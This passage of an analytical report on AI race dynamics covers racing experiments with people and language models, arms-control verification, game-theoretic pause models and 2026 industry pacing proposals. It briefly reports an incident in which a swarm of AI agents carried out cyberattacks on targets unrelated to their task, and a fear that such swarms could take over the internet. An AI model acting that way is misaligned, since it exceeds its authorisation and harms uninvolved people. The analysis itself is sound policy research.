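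In the experiment, each player could still hope to become the incumbent, and both spent more. This is evidence against the idea that a race slows down once somebody is ahead. The standard model predicts that inequality between rivals reduces spending because the weaker one eases off.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

Spending contests do not include danger. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which uses a game based on Han's evolutionary models.

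Each player runs a company racing against one other. In each round, safe development moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe development moves it 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company in front at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and if the two are tied, they split the prize.

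Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk, but not the loser's. A winner that always chose unsafe development loses everything with probability p, and one that chose it half the time loses everything with probability p/2.

Players also earn something in each round. Two safe companies earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Over nine rounds, two companies that are always safe each expect 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. Two that are always unsafe each expect 50 plus 18, or 68, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only when 68(1 − p) is less than 59, which means p must be above about 13 percent, the threshold mentioned earlier.

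| Maximum risk, p | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

*Own calculation from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. Each figure is what the first company expects to earn.*

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a single round of this game is a Deadlock game, not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe companies earn more in it than two safe ones. The round alone gives the companies no reason to want an agreement, so their only reason is the risk to the winner at the end.

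Always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a company can gain by making one unsafe choice and otherwise playing safe. It then finishes half a step ahead of a safe rival and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, its own risk is under 7 percent and it expects about 103 units (own calculation). Safe development looks secure in the table at a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent because a company that is always unsafe earns less than 59 units, even against a safe rival. The race resembles an all-pay auction, where even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, and a modest agreement is hard to keep in such a contest.

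### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

People's behaviour was much less extreme than the theory predicts. In the paper's evolutionary model, where players copy strategies that earn more, almost everyone races when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, and almost nobody does at 90 percent. Real players raced less than the model predicts at the two lower risks, where racing earned more, and more than it predicts at 90 percent, where racing was nearly certain to ruin an unsafe winner. The model comes close to the data only when payoffs weakly influence which strategies spread.

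Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People played no more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict what they did in the race. The 10 percent group was added later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices is hard to interpret because 67 of its 97 players were from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

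The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, a player whose rival had just been unsafe had more than twice the odds of being unsafe in the next round (own calculation from the regression). The evidence is weaker in the analysis registered in advance, where chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the estimate about 6 percent of the time.

If people do copy their rivals, they are at least willing to retaliate, which a trigger strategy requires. But copying can also keep a conflict going, because after a single unsafe choice, two players who always copied each other would take turns making unsafe choices until the race ended.

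The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe. In one analysis, chance alone would produce an effect this large 11 percent of the time. In another, which also accounts for each player's first choice, the figure is just under 5 percent. After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, the estimate is the opposite: players who were further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again (own calculation from the regression). Falling behind may well push people into taking risks, but testing that directly would take a new experiment, for example one that gives one player a random head start.

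### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models into the same two-company race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

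The models also differed in how they responded to danger:

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

*Rounded results from Pham and colleagues for the models, and from Fernández Domingos and Han for people. The figures for people leave out the first round.*

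Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average of 33 percent is about what one would expect if it raced only at the lowest of the three risk levels. Two players who could make a binding deal would agree to do the same, since racing together yields slightly more than mutual safety at 10 percent risk and far less at 60 or 90 percent (own calculation). However, the model played against a copy of itself, which tends to make the same choice, so the result doesn't show that it would cooperate with a different model.

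Human players varied much more from one to the next than GPT-5-nano did from game to game. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. So a model can match the human average and still poorly represent the range of ways people play.

Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the AI models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the gap between the most and least cautious, as measured by the gambling task, was about 5 points. If a company let an AI model make decisions of this kind, a sentence in the model's instructions could affect its choices more than the danger itself.

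It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The experimenters gave the full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when they retold the game as a different story with the same payoffs. The larger models may do much better, but their choices alone can't show whether they were reasoning about the race or reacting to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

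### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues used only the two small OpenAI models in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 to 87 percent of the time. Both took more risks than in two-company races, but neither model's risk-taking rose steadily with the number of companies.

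Pham and colleagues warn against attributing this to the number of companies alone, because the prompts and payoffs also changed. In the larger races, the companies share a fixed benefit of 4 in each round, and each safe company pays a cost of 1. With five companies, each therefore loses 0.2 in a round where all of them are safe. The maximum risk at which mutual safety becomes worthwhile rises from 13 percent with two companies to about 20 percent with three and 33 percent with five (own calculation from the payoff formulas). An increase in unsafe choices could mean that the players find it harder to cooperate, or just that they have less reason to.

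### From small prizes to real companies

A volunteer playing for £2 may not think very hard. A company with billions at stake can hire people to work out the best strategy, and a government can consult experts, so both should make fewer mistakes. Larger stakes would not remove the desire to win, though, and the people who lead AI companies may want to win more than the average volunteer does.

Companies also get less practice. Much of the improvement in these experiments came from playing up to ten games, each with a new partner and no history. Frontier AI developers play only one game with one another and can't start again after a disaster. The volunteers' first few games, where they spent the most, may therefore be a better guide to how developers will behave than the later ones.

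The experiments also made cooperation harder than it is in real life, because the players were strangers who could not negotiate or make promises. The studies therefore test only whether restraint emerges without discussion. They give good reason to doubt that AI developers will slow down just because it is possible in theory, but they are much weaker evidence against a negotiated agreement with inspections.

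A better experiment would let players talk, offer them an agreement to spend nothing, and count how often someone breaks it. It could also vary how quickly players learn of a breach and whether the player who broke the agreement loses money. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 with an 80 percent chance of another round. If a breach is discovered only after three rounds, the relevant discount factor is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

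| Version of the contest | Discount factor between breach and response | Needed to keep the agreement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players learn of a breach after one round | 0.80 | 0.67 | Can hold |
| Players learn of a breach after three rounds | 0.51 | 0.67 | Breaks |
| Three rounds, and every player receives 50 a round regardless | 0.51 | 0.67 | Breaks |
| Three rounds, and players receive 50 a round until a breach comes to light | 0.51 | 0.40 | Can hold |

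*Own calculation from the formulas for repeated Tullock contests.*

If people kept the agreement only in the versions where the table predicts it can hold, that would strongly support both fast detection and conditional contracts. If talking alone kept the agreement going in all four versions, trust would matter more than the formulas allow. The experimenters would also have to delay news of who won each round, because a player who kept losing would start to suspect the other of cheating.

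Fernández Domingos and Han suggest similar additions to their race, including monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown. If the winner's setback wiped out the loser's earnings too, researchers could also test whether a shared danger makes people more careful, or whether they race anyway because they expect their rival to.

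## Can nations detect cheating early enough?

In the laboratory contests, players learned what their rival had done after every round. But governments hide their military programmes from each other, and no court can force them to keep a promise. Each government has to discover for itself that the other has broken the agreement, and respond before the other's head start becomes permanent.

Inspections seem the obvious answer, but governments often refuse them, even when both sides would gain from the agreement that the inspections would protect.

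### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely cut their forces together. The world's militaries spent about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and joint cuts could save money without changing the balance of power. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why such cuts are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

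In their model, one state can arm secretly while another tries to catch it. In each period the secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the arming state than being caught and punished, and S is the value that the two states together lose if the agreement collapses. The agreement can hold if

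δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses that reward. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 per period and have a discount factor of 0.95, so the benefits are worth 200 in total. One state monitors the other, and a war now would leave the monitoring state with 110 and the monitored state with 70. A secret programme would cost the monitored state 1 per period and have a 10 percent chance of success, and success would let that state demand 140. The agreement can hold if the chance of detection is at least 22 percent per period. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed, the chance of detection has to be at least 56 percent (own calculation).

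A state whose spies and satellites can detect cheating early enough needs no inspectors. Otherwise the other state has to open its territory to inspectors, who may learn where its defences are weak while looking for banned weapons. In the example with a 10 percent chance of success, the agreement fails if this knowledge raises the value of war to the monitoring state from 110 to more than about 124 (own calculation). The monitoring state's option of attacking and the inspected state's option of expelling the inspectors and arming are then together worth more than the agreement.

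If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, Coe and Vaynman show, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had concealed them also guarded Saddam Hussein, and some of the suspect sites were palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, though that assumes weapons were the main reason for the invasion.

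Better inspection methods can help nations detect cheating. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty lasted for decades, but the parties have since abandoned it, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

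### What the Washington Naval Treaty left out

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the agreement restricted the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

The United States, Britain and Japan accepted an unequal ratio of 15:15:10 for their largest warships. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in the terms because the Americans would have to reduce a fleet that threatened Japanese interests.

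The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Coe and Vaynman quote British officials who were sure they would soon hear of any new battleship.

The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but reached no agreement. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, so a reliable check would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

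| | Limited in 1922? | How rivals could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Spies and press reports | Very few new ones for a decade |
| Exact tonnage of each ship | Yes | Spies could miss a small excess | Japan cheated |
| Number of cruisers | No | Spies and press reports | Navies put more emphasis on large cruisers |
| Armies and air forces | No | Intrusive inspections | Competition continued |

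The shift to cruisers shows the risk of partial limits. *Warships After Washington* (Pen & Sword) describes it as a consequence of the 1922 treaty. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan had to negotiate new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines (EBSCO, *London Naval Treaty*). According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the 1922 treaty still stopped the arms race and reduced spending on warships, despite extensive Japanese cheating.

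The British Admiralty considered small breaches of the naval treaties' tonnage limits unimportant because a large one would be easy to see. The treaty system broke down in the 1930s after political changes in Japan and Germany led both countries to abandon it, which better detection would not have prevented.

### When a country would want a moratorium

States must also want an agreement on AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when self-interest would lead a state to support a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field.

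In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does C worth of harm to each state, and C can exceed the value of winning safely. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused never does.

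The odds of winning follow the logit rule. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the safety of racing (0.85) and σ the uncertainty about the technology. B is (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing improves the odds against a rival that pauses. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, the condition for pausing is

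C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1

For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, and each pauses above 8.9 whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each does best by copying its rival, so they could end up racing even though both would prefer to pause.

| Leader's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
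|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

*Own calculation from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.*

A lead can therefore help or hurt cooperation. If C is 2, equal states could both pause, but with a lead of 0.1 the laggard always races, so the leader races too. If C is 5, equal states might still race, but a leader ahead by 0.1 would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would pause too. When only the leader pauses, the laggard is gambling on its small chance of winning, like the desperate laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model.

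A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Halving the winner's advantage lowers the two thresholds for equal states to 0.3 and 3.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds less (own calculations).

"Pausing" in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, because a state that pauses can still win, and does so half the time against an equal that also pauses. A real halt would postpone the benefits of winning, so an impatient state would need to fear catastrophe more than these thresholds suggest.

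Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are raising their estimates of the cost of catastrophe, C, citing opinion polls, open letters by experts and new government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts C at 1 or at 10. Their model also leaves out monitoring, so it can't show whether two states that want to pause could trust each other to do it.

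### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think trust is the main obstacle. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

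If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, that rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

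Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses the last two numbers, which would contradict the argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine (own calculation).

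That required level of trust is low, but it depends on a lone racer getting a payoff of only 2. If the payoff were 9, the required trust would rise to one half, and if it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma (own calculations). People who favour racing are likely to dispute the payoff of 2, because they expect the winner to keep control of its AI and benefit enormously. Roussel and colleagues' model allows for both views, since whether the states face a trust dilemma depends on C.

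*The Manhattan Trap* itself describes a case in which a state would race. If the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, then building is the safer choice. Verification could reverse that decision by lowering the estimated chance that China will build one to below 10 percent.

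Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. Drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), they argue that arms control works best when a military technology is easy to tell apart from civilian uses and is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think superintelligence projects could meet both.

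Satellite images can show data centres, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a stronger model. In this respect, a data centre is more like a 1930s aircraft factory than a battleship under construction. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. A limit on large training runs could therefore push competition towards better algorithms, just as the naval treaty pushed it towards cruisers.

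### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

A verification system that works at first may become too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both pause their work on more capable AI but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that cheats later in the pause has more chips to cheat with.

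A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the agreement would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice its original lag, because about 81 percent of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries, and those run out as the gap closes. After 24 months of compliance, it would need only 5.74 months.

Detection can deter cheating even when it isn't certain. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because its rival resumes work too. Complying is therefore the better choice when the chance of being caught in time is above about 32 percent.

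If inspectors find breaches at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding one within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up (w = 12), so a detection rate of about 0.032 per month gives the required 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. The agreement therefore fails 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

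| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

*Rounded results from Gan. Without an agreement, each country gets 1.0.*

The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting at all. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if responses are delayed by two months, or if computing power doubles every three months. If both countries commit to equal safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 because it becomes more valuable. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

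More evenly matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

This level of deterrence would also leave a determined cheat with a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for (own calculation). A government that feared irrational leaders, or expected defeat to be permanent, would probably want the extra monitoring.

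Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and assumes the national payoffs. The model leaves out false alarms and renegotiation, and its monitoring cost excludes the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. Adding Coe and Vaynman's trade-off could easily double that cost, which would be enough to rule out the agreement.

The calculation also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then resumes work and still reaches the final level of AI first. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

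If the example's mild risks are replaced with the much higher ones in Gan's main scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest advantage?

Chips that report on their own use could make monitoring faster and less intrusive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could confirm that a data centre was following agreed rules without disclosing everything else the chips were doing.

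Their test of stability depends on what the first country to cheat can expect. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe in a race and q is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − p)q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, q has to be below 0.74. Two equal countries that start racing together each have a q of 0.5, so the agreement can tolerate a fairly large head start. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56. Once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U.)

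Assuming that losing is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the limit on q falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a cheater risks less (own calculation).

The secure processors could support two kinds of agreement. In one, chips only report what they are doing, so a country that discovers a breach can abandon the rules immediately. In the other, chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires approval from all or most members. Under this apparently stricter agreement, a country that secretly evaded the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the reporting agreement would probably give the first country to cheat a smaller advantage.

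Under the reporting agreement, every member keeps powerful chips that it could turn to forbidden work at once, so its collapse could start a sudden and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie would favour locked chips if a few hours of unrestricted use could bring decisive victory, but they don't currently find that plausible.

Neither kind works if a country can build a secret data centre with ordinary chips or tamper with the secure processors. Factory checks would help, since testing one finished chip in every thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Countries would also need to track the chips and search for hidden facilities, which could bring back the intrusive inspections that the processors were meant to avoid.

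The leading country may need better terms to join. In the main example, if it has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. The lagging country could make up the difference with concessions worth 8 percent of the agreement's value (own calculation).

### Measuring detection and catch-up times

All these models rely on assumptions about how quickly a country could discover a breach, or how much a head start would help. Experiments could replace some of those assumptions. A government could ask one team to hide a forbidden training run in its own data centres while another team searched for it using only the methods a treaty would allow. Repeating the exercise would show how often detection is slow, which matters more than the average detection time.

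Catch-up time is harder to measure. Researchers could record how long trailing developers take to match each new leading model, and estimate how much of that progress comes from copying rather than their own research. They would need to update their estimate of catch-up time as computing power grew, because a figure from the start of a pause would soon be too high.

The two measurements would then provide a direct test. Suppose that a government wants a 90 percent chance of finding a breach before its rival catches up, and that inspectors find breaches at a constant average rate.

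| | Catch-up time in Gan's example | Longest acceptable average detection time | The same, if responding takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.3 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |

*Own calculation.*

If trials showed that inspectors usually needed six months to detect cheating, a long pause would be unsafe by this standard. If they needed one month, the case for an agreement would be much stronger, as long as inspections didn't expose too many other secrets.

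Response time may be the hardest part to test, because it depends on politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A government that spent six months debating whether to respond would use up the entire catch-up time after 24 months, even if its inspectors had found the breach on the first day.

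## Would the agreements AI developers propose hold, and would they be legal?

Companies in the same country can enforce a contract with each other in court, which rival governments cannot do. But for American AI developers the courts are more of a threat than a help, because US judges treat most agreements between competitors to produce less as illegal. The leading developers nevertheless started to talk publicly in 2026 about slowing down together.

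### From a diagnosis to an offer

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Felstead adds that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors. A lab that thinks so will keep racing even if it cares only about safety.

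Appeals to conscience had little effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build better AI systems), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Anthropic acknowledged that they would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

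A developer that makes an offer like this gives up nothing until the others accept. If every developer made it, they could all keep their word and end up with either everyone pausing or nobody pausing. Two firms in the pacing model are in the same position when the danger is moderate. Waiting for everyone also gives each developer a veto. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five join would be 59 percent. With eight developers, it would be 43 percent (own calculation).

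In July, over 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and chief scientists and co-founders. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop by itself, but the industry could do that only if its companies acted together. The more serious weakness is that the signers made no promises, so no one can detect a violation.

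### The September essay and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down how quickly they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, partly named after Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models online. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

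In the pacing model, shared evidence of danger makes restraint easier. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to them.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
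- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The replies came within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too, while Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Musk's reply, unlike Altman's, named nothing his company would do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

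President Trump rejected the idea and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

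The contest formulas support him on small cuts. Four equal firms in a repeated Tullock contest need a discount factor of only 0.10 to keep an agreement to spend 10 percent less. They need 0.41 to halve their spending and 0.80 to end it (own calculation). But the formulas assume that everyone can see what everyone else spends, and it may be hard to tell whether a country is secretly still going "extremely fast".

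### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also set out what he wanted from Congress and announced two new restraints.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model in research on making future models more capable.

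Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it (own calculation). But a delay that sets one company back substantially may do little to slow the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the progress still happens because research continues while the training run is on hold.

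The waiting period does more if the company keeps it up, because it delays the help that each new model gives in building the next:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

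*Median estimates reported by Lifland. The 60- to 90-day estimate assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.*

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. At 2 to 3 days gained per six-week delay, gaining one year would take well over a hundred delays (own calculation). This comparison is slightly unfair because the delay was meant to improve security and alignment rather than to gain time. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. In the pacing model, that speeds up safety work and means developers give up less by holding back.

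Amodei also wrote that he still thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Rivals will probably discount the June offer to join a pause, because the company making it considers a pause infeasible.

### How the proposals measure up

None of this is contractually binding, so no rival could sue Anthropic for resuming its training run early. The evaluators, the delay and the wait are one company's publicly announced commitments to itself. The June offer is conditional, and the July letter and Musk's reply are statements of support.

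The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is also mostly a statement of support, although governments signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

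| Proposal or action | Who is included | What it limits | Who can see a breach | How fast others can respond | What compliance earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer | Developers at or near the frontier, if all join | Frontier development | Nobody until they set up verification | Unsettled | The others' restraint |
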